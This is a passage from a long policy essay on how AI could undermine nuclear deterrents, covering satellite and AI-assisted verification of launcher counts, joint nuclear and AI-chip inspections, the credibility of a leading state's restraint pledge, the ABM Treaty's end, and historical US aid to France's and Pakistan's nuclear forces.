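| Whether silos contain missiles | Open chosen silo doors as a satellite passes | Knowledge of which silos are empty |
| Number of mobile launchers | Mark them and show them at base; remove or conceal simple markings on patrol | Labelled pictures of real launchers; the number away from base |
| Number of submarines and their missiles | Open hatches in port; announce departures from underground bases | A warning to hunters waiting outside |
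| Number and location of bombers | Paint codes that satellites can read | Little, as the bombers stand on known airfields |
| Number of warheads on a missile | Remove the nose cover during a satellite pass | The location of a missile that is temporarily out of service |
| Whether warheads leave storage | Put sand, chains or radar reflectors on access roads | The moment when a state begins arming its launchers |

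AI would do much of the routine work. It would find, classify and count bombers in radar images, then direct sharper cameras to read the bombers' codes when the sky was clear. It would also compare successive radar images of storage sites to detect disturbed ground or vehicle tracks. Inspectors would need to visit less often, if at all.

Commercial satellites that resolve 30 cm can see into an open silo, but perhaps not well enough to tell whether it contains a missile. An image that Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American spy satellites can resolve 10 cm or better. But even these satellites can't distinguish real warheads from dummies under a missile's nose cover, so they could establish only the maximum number of warheads.

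The plan for storage sites seems the most dangerous. States that store warheads away from their launchers, as Pakistan does and China mostly does, are especially vulnerable while they bring the two together. A sensor that reports the first truck to leave would reassure a peaceful neighbour, but an attacker would also learn from it that there was little time left to strike before the warheads reached their launchers.

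Morić and Korda anticipate persistent satellite coverage that could monitor all traffic in and out of warhead sites. States could then move stored warheads freely within an agreed area, but could not take them out unnoticed. Although this monitoring would help arms control, it is close to the continuous tracking of vehicles that a restraint pledge is meant to prevent. A state that accepted both the pledge and an arms control agreement that relied on such monitoring would have to choose between them on this point.

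### Making the count less useful for targeting

The six-hour delay in satellite images that would protect mobile launchers would hardly affect a count, which is still useful a week later. But the delay would not protect silos or depots, and it would make loading a missile unnoticed easier. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites have to pass more often than every 12 hours, but analysts don't need the images immediately.

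States could allow only images too coarse to identify types of vehicle. According to the figures Morić and Korda cite, a resolution of about 1.2 to 2.5 metres can show an open silo door, while recognising a type of vehicle takes about 60 cm. States could also have the host put a radar reflector on each launcher during a display, so that analysts could count bright spots rather than study vehicles. Crews would remove the reflectors before going on patrol. But a limit on resolution would erode, because companies already sell images that software has sharpened.

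**Sampling** looks more promising for silos. Opening all of China's 320 new silos would help an attacker a lot, because it would show which 100 or so hold missiles. The attacker might then need only about 100 weapons, instead of enough to hit every silo.

Suppose China declared 100 loaded silos but had secretly filled 200. Inspectors could choose 20 of China's silos at random and ask to see them within a few hours, before China could move many missiles. They would expect to find about six loaded silos if China was honest and about 12 or 13 if it was cheating. If they treated ten or more as a warning, they would detect the cheating about nine times out of ten and wrongly suspect an honest China about one time in 20. China would have exposed only 6 per cent of its silos, and it could later move any missiles the inspectors had seen.

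Both sides could send raw images to a jointly run data centre, where agreed software would count the launchers and release only the total. A state planning an attack would then not get labelled images for training its own software. A state with few satellites could also get counts it trusted more than a rival's word. But the centre would be a tempting target for hackers, and each side could still keep copies of images from its own satellites.

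These measures apply only to the images that a state agrees to handle this way. A leading state with a large private satellite fleet could follow all the rules at the shared centre and still use its other images to track launchers. The measures therefore complement a cap on satellites but can't replace it.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Verification can fail even when neither side intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must be thorough enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so revealing that the monitored side becomes easier to defeat. A state may refuse inspections because they would also reveal information that an adversary could use against it.

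In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other monitors it. Leaving out the small discount for future benefits, the monitored state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value created by the deal, which the cheater loses if caught. G is how much better off the cheater is when newly armed than when punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

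Suppose S is 4, G is 20, k is 0.5, and a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period. The monitor then needs at least a 31 per cent chance of catching it. If AI doubled the chance of success to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the monitor would need at least an 84 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how faster weapons development could make once-adequate monitoring inadequate.

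There is also an upper limit on monitoring. If it reveals so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces, the monitored state can't safely accept it. A deal is possible only if the monitoring required for trust is below this limit. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat.

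The most relevant case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspections. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Washington took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

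This case complicates Morić and Korda's claim that refusal to cooperate is a better sign of a violation than what inspectors usually find. That may be true between Russia and the United States, which can each reveal a good deal without much risk, but a weaker state may refuse out of fear rather than to hide a violation.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles had a better outcome. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled on access to only one missile plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

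### Nuclear and AI inspections together

A weak nuclear state that gave up frontier AI might have to let inspectors check its launchers and warheads, and let others check that it was not secretly training advanced models. Based on Coe and Vaynman's argument, accepting both kinds of inspection would probably be harder than accepting either alone.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a small violation changes the balance more. For the same reason, a state's promise to do no frontier AI work at all should need especially close monitoring. But such a state can safely reveal less about its nuclear forces, because an attacker gains much more from learning the positions of ten launchers if the state has 30 than if it has 300. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also says that monitoring is harder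 to combine with security when forces are relatively small.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. Those facts could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from the same records, including old ones they had kept.

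Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, and the other side then demands more access. Politics can decide the outcome even when the two sides' positions look close. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a full nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They settled on a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

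The two kinds of inspection could also conflict at the same sites. A tunnel large enough for missile launchers is large enough for a data centre, and as Baker pointed out, hidden AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material. Inspectors who suspected an illegal data centre would want to look inside the tunnel, where they might learn how many launchers it held and where the exits were. If the state refused, the inspectors couldn't tell whether it was protecting missiles or chips.

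Inspectors could check a tunnel for large AI training runs, without learning what else is inside, by measuring its electricity use. Ten thousand modern AI chips need more than 10 megawatts, while a tunnel full of parked missile launchers needs much less. Inspectors could agree to put a sealed meter on the power line that reports only whether use has exceeded, say, 1 megawatt. They would also have to check for hidden generators, perhaps by looking from outside for escaping heat. The meter would not detect a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

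Daley calls this kind of separation "filterability", and adds that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for AI chips against a determined government. Separate nuclear and AI inspectors could help a little, but their reports might still reach the same intelligence agency, which could combine them. If military computing rose suddenly during activity at a warhead depot, the agency would learn more from the two reports together than from either alone.

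The weak state would also want the right, as under START I, to suspend inspections and disperse its launchers in a crisis. Suspending AI inspections as well would be risky, because a long suspension would give the state time to train a forbidden model. It could instead suspend only the nuclear inspections and leave the power meters at its data centres running. Its rival would lose sight of the launchers for a while, but would still know whether a large data centre had started up.

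## Whether a leading AI power could make the pledge credible

Inspections can show whether a state is keeping a promise now, but not whether it will still want to in ten years, when its AI may be far better and the other side will have closed its own laboratories. That depends partly on what the state has to give up to keep the promise. The United States, the state most likely to lead in AI, would have to give up a policy that presidents of both parties have kept for decades.

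### What Washington would give up

President Biden's guidance required nuclear planners to "maintain counterforce capabilities to reduce potential adversaries' ability to employ nuclear weapons", according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). It also rejected minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to punish an attacker. Trachtenberg's *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026) quotes nearly the same language from President Obama's 2013 guidance. According to Acton's *Optimal Deterrence*, the first Trump administration went further and aimed to prevent any more nuclear use by an enemy that had launched a large attack.

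China has asked the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, the idea that neither country can escape the other's retaliation, and Washington has traditionally refused. The strategy review led by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, may soften that position. In August 2026 he told a conference that neither country could "absolutely dominate" the other, because each is nuclear-armed. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that this came close to accepting mutual vulnerability. In a speech three months earlier, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026), Colby also argued that American strategy couldn't sensibly aim at the complete destruction of an opposing state.

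Colby stressed that he had no policy change to announce and that the review would stay secret, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told the same outlet that he expected the United States to keep its damage-limitation capabilities against Russia or China, and only postpone the problem of limiting damage from both at once. Congress has paid to reopen launch tubes on missile submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for loading more warheads on land-based missiles.

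A state that forgoes using AI to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents gains little if it changes its policy in secret. Planners in Beijing can't rely on a policy they haven't seen, and the next administration could reverse it just as secretly.

### The case for keeping counterforce

Not all arguments for counterforce depend on winning a nuclear war. In *Trump's Nuclear Review*, Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), five former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, argue that deterrence works by threatening what enemy leaders value most. For Moscow and Beijing, that includes their nuclear forces as well as their regimes, secret police and arms industries. They also warn that many allies doubt the United States would risk a war for them unless it could at least partly protect its own territory. Allies who lost confidence might build their own nuclear weapons, and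 Edelman and colleagues already see signs of this in South Korea, Japan, Poland and Germany.

Trachtenberg adds a moral and legal argument. American policy has rejected the deliberate targeting of civilians since the mid-1970s, and he considers a strategy of threatening cities incompatible with the law of war. The Heritage Foundation (2026) refers to a "downdraft effect" described by Vipin Narang, one of Edelman's co-authors, in which an enemy who fears for its nuclear forces will be more reluctant to start even a conventional war, because the war might escalate.

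Acton, who codirects the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the United States needs to deter attacks on allies but thinks it can do so without counterforce. He would aim American nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and war-supporting industry, and say so publicly. The United States would still rule out deliberate attacks on cities, which answers much of Trachtenberg's objection, although a large attack on industry would kill enormous numbers of people. In reply to Edelman and colleagues' first argument, Acton doubts that Russian or Chinese leaders who had already lost their armies and economies would care much about losing their missiles too.

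He also argues that counterforce leads to more deaths on balance, because it makes nuclear war more likely while preventing only some of the deaths. This depends on the size of the two effects. If counterforce prevents a fraction *s* of the deaths in a nuclear war, it saves lives overall only if the proportional increase in the chance of war is less than *s*/(1 − *s*). If it prevents 20 per cent of the deaths, it does net harm when it raises the chance of war by more than a quarter. At 50 per cent, it would have to more than double the chance of war to do net harm, and at 90 per cent it would have to multiply it by more than ten.

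Acton thinks the figure is low today, and the difficulty of finding submarines and launchers supports his view. But AI might raise the figure, and American leaders would then have the most to lose from a restraint pledge just when other states most wanted one.

### How Moscow and Beijing see American intentions

Russian and Chinese leaders already describe American programmes as part of a plan to escape retaliation. In a joint statement in May 2025, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. They objected that the United States was ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and that the programme would encourage the development of ways to disable missiles before launch. According to Acton, the Kremlin has also threatened to enlarge its nuclear force in response.

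The suspicion is older than Golden Dome. In 2006 Lieber and Press argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's nuclear arsenal in a first strike. Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister who was not hostile to the West, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the article had had an explosive effect in Russia, where even commentators who were not usually anti-American took it for the official American position. If an article by two professors can cause that much alarm, a reassuring speech by one official is unlikely to undo it.

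Some Chinese scholars are less fearful. Wu, for instance, inferred that Beijing has been content with only a fair chance of retaliating. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, blames the state of US-China nuclear relations more on widening gaps in perception than on deliberate strategy. If he is right, a pledge could help by correcting mistaken fears, but the same gaps would make the pledge harder to believe.

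Restraint can also look like weakness. CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reports in a workshop summary that the United States has not adapted its strategic forces to Russia's new weapons or China's build-up, and argues that this can only strengthen the view in Moscow and Beijing that America is in decline. That is an American guess about foreign opinion, but it is hard for other states to tell whether a state that stops building a weapon has chosen restraint, run out of money or found something better.

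Even American supporters of arms control can propose terms that would alarm the other side. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper 2025) recommends a treaty that would set equal limits on American, Russian and Chinese weapons and ban or tightly restrict mobile intercontinental missiles and long-range nuclear torpedoes. Mobile missiles are among Russia's and China's best means of surviving a first strike, and the United States has no mobile intercontinental missiles.

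A declaration alone can achieve little. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2020 that he could drive a truck through that policy. China has no obvious reason to put more trust in an American pledge not to use AI for counterforce.

### What the leader would get in return

Pimpale thinks that the leading state would have no reason to join a treaty that benefited only the lagging state, and that arms control treaties have worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. But the leading state would gain something if its rival felt safer.

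One benefit is a lower risk of accidental war. A rival that trusts its second strike has less need to launch on warning or let junior officers fire. Under either policy, a false alarm could lead the rival to destroy the leader's cities, however advanced the leader's AI was. This benefit doesn't shrink as the lead grows, unless the leader also acquires a nearly perfect missile defence.

A pledge might also help the leader avoid an arms race. Acton cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that American nuclear weapons will cost $756 billion between 2023 and 2032. Most of that pays for existing forces and their replacements, which a pledge wouldn't make cheaper, but a pledge could save the cost of adding warheads every time Russia or China did. By Pimpale's cost-exchange reasoning, however, a state with a large AI lead could afford to win such a race, so the saving is worth most to a leader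 that isn't very far ahead.

A third benefit is protection for the leader's AI industry. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent might sabotage training runs or even bomb data centres. Karl Mueller, in a collection edited by Kreps and colleagues for RAND and Perry World House, describes three ways to prevent such attacks: making them fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance or rewards. Reassurance is more valuable against covert sabotage because threats work badly when the victim may not know whom to punish. But Pimpale expects sabotage to work only before the lead becomes overwhelming, so this incentive to reassure rivals also fades as the lead grows.

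The best answer to Pimpale is that the pledge would be half of an exchange. The rival would give up frontier AI and the leader would give up one use of it, so each would make a real sacrifice. The leader gains more from this exchange when the rival is close behind. A state five years behind has little to offer, while one six months behind could offer a great deal, including time for the leader to develop AI more carefully. But the closer state also has the best chance of catching up, and so the least reason to accept.

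Cooper argues that nuclear rivals negotiate seriously only when it serves their interests, and that some limited arms racing helped produce the ABM Treaty. By that logic, a state that plans to give up its AI programme can use it as a bargaining chip, and would be foolish to close it before asking for assurances.

### Bargaining before the threats are known

Both sides therefore have reasons to bargain early, but Aarne and Petrie explain that this creates a problem for the weaker state. It might let the leader go ahead on condition that the leader develops no foreseeable technology that would undermine the weaker state's deterrent, such as advanced missile defence. Some years later, the leader's AI systems might discover an unforeseen way to find submarines. The two sides would then have to decide whether the promise covers it, at a time when the leader is far ahead in wealth and technology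 and the weaker state no longer has an AI programme to trade.

The threatened state would still have its nuclear weapons, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, and could try to use them as leverage for a better bargain. But the new discovery threatens those same weapons, so the state's negotiating position would be weaker than before and could get worse each month.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger can offer generous terms today and mean them, but it can't easily stop its future leaders from demanding better ones. The specimen clause's ban on any new system with a disarming effect would help settle what the promise covered, but it would not give the forgoing state a way to enforce that promise.

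A lagging state that foresees this may demand a limit on the lead itself while it still has something to offer, and the leader will probably resist. As a compromise, the leader could keep its civilian lead but give the lagging state a veto over AI research on sensors, cyberattack and missile defence. The veto would cover many of the unforeseen threats, though the leader would probably have to show its rival a good deal of secret work.

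### How the ABM Treaty ended

The United States has made and abandoned one promise not to undermine Russia's deterrent. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and the treaty lasted through six presidencies. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, claiming that he needed the approval of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case, and the treaty ended on the president's decision alone.

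Putin called the decision a mistake but said it posed no threat to Russia's security. Russia did abandon START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But weeks earlier, in May 2002, the two presidents had signed a new treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. At the time, the United States seemed to have suffered almost no consequences for leaving.

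The more serious consequences came later. In March 2018 Putin presented a series of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Poseidon torpedo and a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal and complained that nobody had listened to Russia's warnings. This may be partly an excuse, since work on the glider goes back to Soviet times and Russia had other reasons to modernise. But all three weapons are suited to getting past missile defences, and the loss of the treaty gave their supporters a good argument for them.

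The episode weakens confidence in such promises, but it is somewhat reassuring about what happens when a state abandons one. Bush withdrew openly, gave the required notice and cited a threat other than Russia. Russia's deterrent also survived, and more than 20 years later the United States still has far too few interceptors to stop a Russian attack.

Russia had plenty of time to adapt because missile defence was slow and difficult to build. The United States broke ground on silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end, but the first interceptor wasn't in place until July 2004, about 31 months after Bush gave notice. If a leading state already had an AI model that could find submarines in old sonar recordings, it could start using the model on the day the notice expired. A forgoing state might also be less able than Russia was to invent a response, because it would have given up the AI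 that could help.

### Making the promise costly to break

No single measure could bind a powerful state for decades, but several could make breaking the promise slower, more visible or more expensive.

| Measure | How the leading state could escape it | What the forgoing state would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visible force limits | Build more, or make better use of what it has | New satellites, missiles and interceptors, but not better software |
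| Ban in law or in the budget | Repeal it, or spend from a secret budget | Repeal, but not secret spending |
| Reciprocal exposure | Build defences or remove the other side's leverage | Usually a good deal |
| Staged concessions | Stop at any stage, or cheat between stages | An open halt, but perhaps not cheating |
| Notice of withdrawal | Prepare in secret, then give notice | The notice itself |

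Acton expects China and Russia to doubt any renunciation of counterforce at first, but thinks they would slowly come to believe it if they saw that the United States was not adding warheads to match theirs. This is sensible for today's forces, but with AI, a stable number of warheads could mean either that Washington had given up counterforce or that it had learned to do it with fewer weapons. In the earlier example, continuous radar coverage reduced the weapons needed against each launcher in open country to seven, or 924 for all 132 of China's intercontinental missile launchers.

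Acton's suggestions for a crisis or conventional war are more useful here. The United States could keep surveillance aircraft away from areas where Russian and Chinese mobile missiles patrol, stop trailing missile submarines in their bastions, and avoid attacking command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If these restraints became routine in peacetime, Russia and China could observe them for years, and any sudden change would serve as a warning. Acton concedes that the restraints would make it harder to fight a conventional war.

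**Legal bans** have a mixed record. In 1985 Congress refused to fund tests of an anti-satellite missile against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium, and the air force abandoned the weapon in 1988. This is a good model for a conditional promise because a Soviet test would have ended the ban automatically. In 1993 Congress went further and banned research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, but it repealed the ban ten years later. The United States now has a low-yield warhead on its submarines. A law would probably last longer than a promise made in a speech and make officials and contractors nervous about breaking it, but ten years is a short time for a state that has given up its AI programme.

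**Reciprocal exposure** requires less trust. Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower left most of its own cities open to attack, so the other didn't have to believe in its good intentions. A leading AI power that kept only a few missile interceptors would be leaving itself exposed in the same way.

Aarne and Petrie describe a newer form of exposure, in which AI chips would need a licence that rival blocs had to renew. A forgoing state could then switch off some of the leader's computing if the leader broke its promise. Giving a rival that power over the whole economy would be reckless, because the rival could use it for blackmail. A licence that covered only military research centres might be tolerable if the leader couldn't move the work elsewhere.

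In another version, the chips would follow rules that nobody could change without signatures from all or most of the parties. A government that wanted to abandon the agreement would first have to make enough chips without the device, which would give others time to respond. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state could find a flaw that freed its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would repair it, and so become the only party not bound by the rules.

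**Staged concessions** would limit how much the forgoing state could lose at once. If it closed a tenth of its AI programme every six months, and the leader took a matching step each time, the state would lose no more than a tenth of the programme to a breach it noticed immediately. But if it took two years to notice a breach involving better software, as an earlier example assumed, it would have closed another four-tenths by then. To keep the loss to a tenth, each stage would have to last at least two years, and the whole exchange at least 20. The last stage is a particular problem because the leader would have nothing further to gain by keeping its pledge. The forgoing state could keep some chips and trained staff in reserve, but both would become less useful as AI advanced.

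The notice period for withdrawal should be at least as long as the state relying on the pledge needs to protect itself. Six months is too short, since nets and decoys might take a year and new submarines could take seven. Notice helps only if the bans on development stay in force until it expires. Otherwise, the leader could finish its preparations before announcing its withdrawal.

A package of these measures would be more credible than any one of them. Measures that left the leader physically unable to disarm its rival quickly, such as low limits on satellites and interceptors, would be the most valuable. Laws and speeches could then slow any attempt to remove those limits.

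### Promising on behalf of private companies

Private companies build most of the best American AI, so the government's pledge would have to cover work it doesn't do itself. International law offers precedents. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit its citizens and companies from doing anything the treaty prohibits the state from doing. A government could likewise license companies that sell AI for military sensing, cyber operations or missile defence, and punish those that broke the rules.

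Enforcing the pledge on AI companies would be harder than licensing rockets. A company may not know what its customers are doing, especially on a classified network that its staff can't access. It also can't withdraw a model once it has published the model for anyone to download. If a company has no offices in the leading state, another government would have to make the promise.

Companies' own restrictions on use add some assurance, but they have changed quickly. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, but dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Google and OpenAI.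 Even if a company refused military work, a competitor might do it instead, as other contractors did when they continued the drone project after Google left.

In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems and shut others out of profitable markets. The standards would help stop a military from secretly using a civilian model to look for submarines. They wouldn't distinguish AI used to hunt missile submarines from AI used to hunt attack submarines, since both uses are military.

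Company employees may be more useful to a forgoing state than company policies. The Google protest became public because thousands of people signed a letter, and a secret programme to find a rival's submarines would also need engineers who might object. The leading state could strengthen this check by legally protecting staff who reported a breach to an agreed international body. However, few governments would protect someone who revealed military secrets to a rival, and a state that used AI for most of the work would need far fewer people who could report a breach.

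## Helping other states secure their own deterrents

The leading state could help the forgoing state make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, either alongside a pledge or instead of one. A pledge protects the forgoing state only while the leading state keeps it, but a submarine made quieter stays quiet even if the leading state changes its mind.

### What a threatened state can do alone

The obvious response to a more capable attacker is to build more weapons. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow from just over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

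Building more missiles is a reasonable response to a slight improvement in an attacker's sensors, but it is hopeless if those sensors become nearly perfect. If an attack destroys a fraction *k* of the missiles before launch, a state that wants *S* of them to survive needs *S*/(1 − *k*). To have 20 left, it needs 40 missiles if the attacker can destroy half of them, 200 if the attacker can destroy 90 per cent, and 2,000 if the attacker can destroy 99 per cent.

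A more varied force would help more. The United States has developed many options it never deployed, according to Generous and colleagues, but smaller nuclear powers probably have no such stock of unused designs.

| Measure | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More missiles and warheads | Billions of dollars and years of work | An arms race; rivals may fear a first strike |
| Keeping launchers dispersed in peacetime | Crews, fuel and guards | Accidents and theft |
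| Harder shelters and launchers | Construction; heavier, slower vehicles | A shelter's position becomes known |
| Faster warning of attack | Satellites and large radars | A launch in response to a false alarm |
| Delegated or automated launch | Little | An unauthorised or mistaken launch |

China is also paying for faster warning. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's assessment, large Chinese ground radars can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away, which may give China time to fire before they land.

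Goldstein and Salib describe some more desperate options, which they call extraordinarily dangerous. If a state feared that AI-guided drones might assassinate its leader, it could let more people order a launch. A weaker state could hide a nuclear stockpile on its own territory and threaten to set it off all at once, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against this, since it involves no missiles. But the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicide.

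The cheapest measures tend to be the riskiest, and a poor or frightened state will be drawn to them. North Korea can't afford a fleet of modern missile submarines, but it can order a colonel to fire if he loses contact with Pyongyang. A leading state within range of those missiles has a selfish reason to pay for something safer.

Resilience also appeals to states that expect to stay in the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who develops advanced AI first. A state that forgoes the race would want the same protection but would have weaker AI to help develop it.

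### What a helper could provide

| Help | What the helper hands over | What it protects | Misuse or hidden weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning data | Live reports of missile launches | Forces that must move or fire before missiles land | The helper could falsify the reports or cut them off |
| Resilient communications | Cables, radios and backup command posts, or designs for them | The order to fire | A hidden off switch; the helper learns the layout |
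| AI tools that find flaws | A model, access to one, or a list of the flaws it has found | Command networks | The recipient could attack others; the helper could hold back flaws |
| Decoys and concealment | Designs for decoys, nets and quieter machinery | Submarines and mobile launchers | The helper can recognise its own decoys; the recipient could hide banned weapons |
| Acceptance of larger or more dispersed forces | Higher treaty limits, or a promise not to match a build-up | The force as a whole | The recipient could use the extra weapons in a first strike |

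Early-warning data can prevent mistakes, but only if the recipient trusts the supplier. If a state's own sensors and a foreign feed each produced one ten-minute false alarm a year, and their errors were independent, the two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. A state that fired only when both reported an attack would therefore almost never fire by mistake, but the supplier could prevent retaliation by leaving a real attack out of the feed. If the state instead fired on either warning, it would have twice as many false alarms as with its own sensors alone. The feed is safest when used to prompt steps a state can reasonably take on a doubtful warning, such as sending launchers out of garrison or telephoning the other side.

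Communications equipment is easier to share safely. The recipient can build it from the helper's designs but choose its own routes and codes, so the helper has only a general idea of how the network works.

AI tools are the most awkward form of help. A model that can find flaws in the recipient's command network can also find them in other countries' networks, and handing it over would give the recipient the frontier AI it had agreed to do without. If the helper ran the model remotely, the helper would see the recipient's network. The two sides could instead run the model on an isolated computer in the recipient's country and wipe the computer afterwards, but the helper would worry that the model had been copied, and the recipient would worry about hidden transmitters.

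A simpler option is for the leading state to share a long list of flaws in commercial hardware and software. The recipient could confirm that each flaw was real without revealing which products it used. But it couldn't know what the list left out. If the leading state had found 100 ways into a network and disclosed 95, it could still use any of the other five. The list would therefore protect the recipient better against third countries than against the leading state.

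States can also search for their own flaws through fail-safe reviews, which are periodic independent checks meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take account of AI. It points out that frontier model developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A state worried about its second strike would have to extend the review to check whether its weapons would fire when ordered to.

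Accepting larger forces is the only form of help in the table that can't contain a hidden weakness. The leading state could favour safer kinds of forces, such as mobile missiles with one warhead, which are hard to find and not much use for destroying silos. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target and a good first-strike weapon.

### American help to France

The closest precedent is the help the United States secretly gave France. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations opposed the French nuclear force, but in 1970 President Richard Nixon decided that, since Washington couldn't stop it, he might as well assist it. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, by the French scholar Bruno Tertrais, lists three motives: to strengthen the Western deterrent, to learn more about French forces, and to keep France in the Western camp.

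Some of the help directly concerned the survival of French nuclear forces. In March 1973, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* passed on an order to help France harden its missiles and silos and to give it information on Soviet missile defences. Two years later, *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* authorised much broader help. American officials could discuss how the Soviet Union might attack French forces and their communications, help France assess its weaknesses, and exchange limited information on silo hardness and submarine quieting. One stated aim was to "decrease the nuclear vulnerability" of French missiles.

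President Ford withheld from France specific information on how well the United States could hunt submarines and destroy hardened targets. France could manage without it because its enemy was the Soviet Union, but a forgoing state would need it because the state helping it would also be the one it feared.

Even this much help came slowly. About ten days after Ford's order, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*, a reply drafted for Schlesinger, proposed delaying any talks on submarine quieting "for as long as possible" because the subject was sensitive. That August President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained to Ford that the talks were going "very slowly", and Kissinger agreed that there was "footdragging".

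Some of the delay was deliberate. In 1973 Nixon had told Giscard's predecessor, Georges Pompidou, that his offer carried no "political price", according to the U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. Within a year the Pentagon was planning to freeze or slow the help because of France's stance at an energy conference. In February 1975 Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" in order to "maintain control and leverage". According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Ford that they should get something for it, and Ford replied that he wanted French cooperation on energy. A rival should expect worse treatment from Washington than France received as an ally.

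Helping France with warheads raised legal problems, so the Americans used what they called "negative guidance". History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) describes American officials helping French scientists indirectly, as in a game of twenty questions. Richard Ullman of Princeton, who exposed the programme in 1989, thought it had "almost certainly" broken American law. The White House denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais writes that a 1985 agreement gave the cooperation a proper legal basis.

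American help didn't make France dependent on the United States. Tertrais judges that France remained more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. But France already had a capable nuclear programme, and it used American advice to improve weapons it was building anyway.

### The locks Pakistan never received

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) revealed that the United States had spent almost $100 million over the six years after the 11 September 2001 attacks helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress lists helicopters, night-vision goggles, intrusion detectors and fences among the reported equipment. The programme was meant to prevent theft, not to help Pakistan survive an Indian attack, but it faced the same problem of trust.

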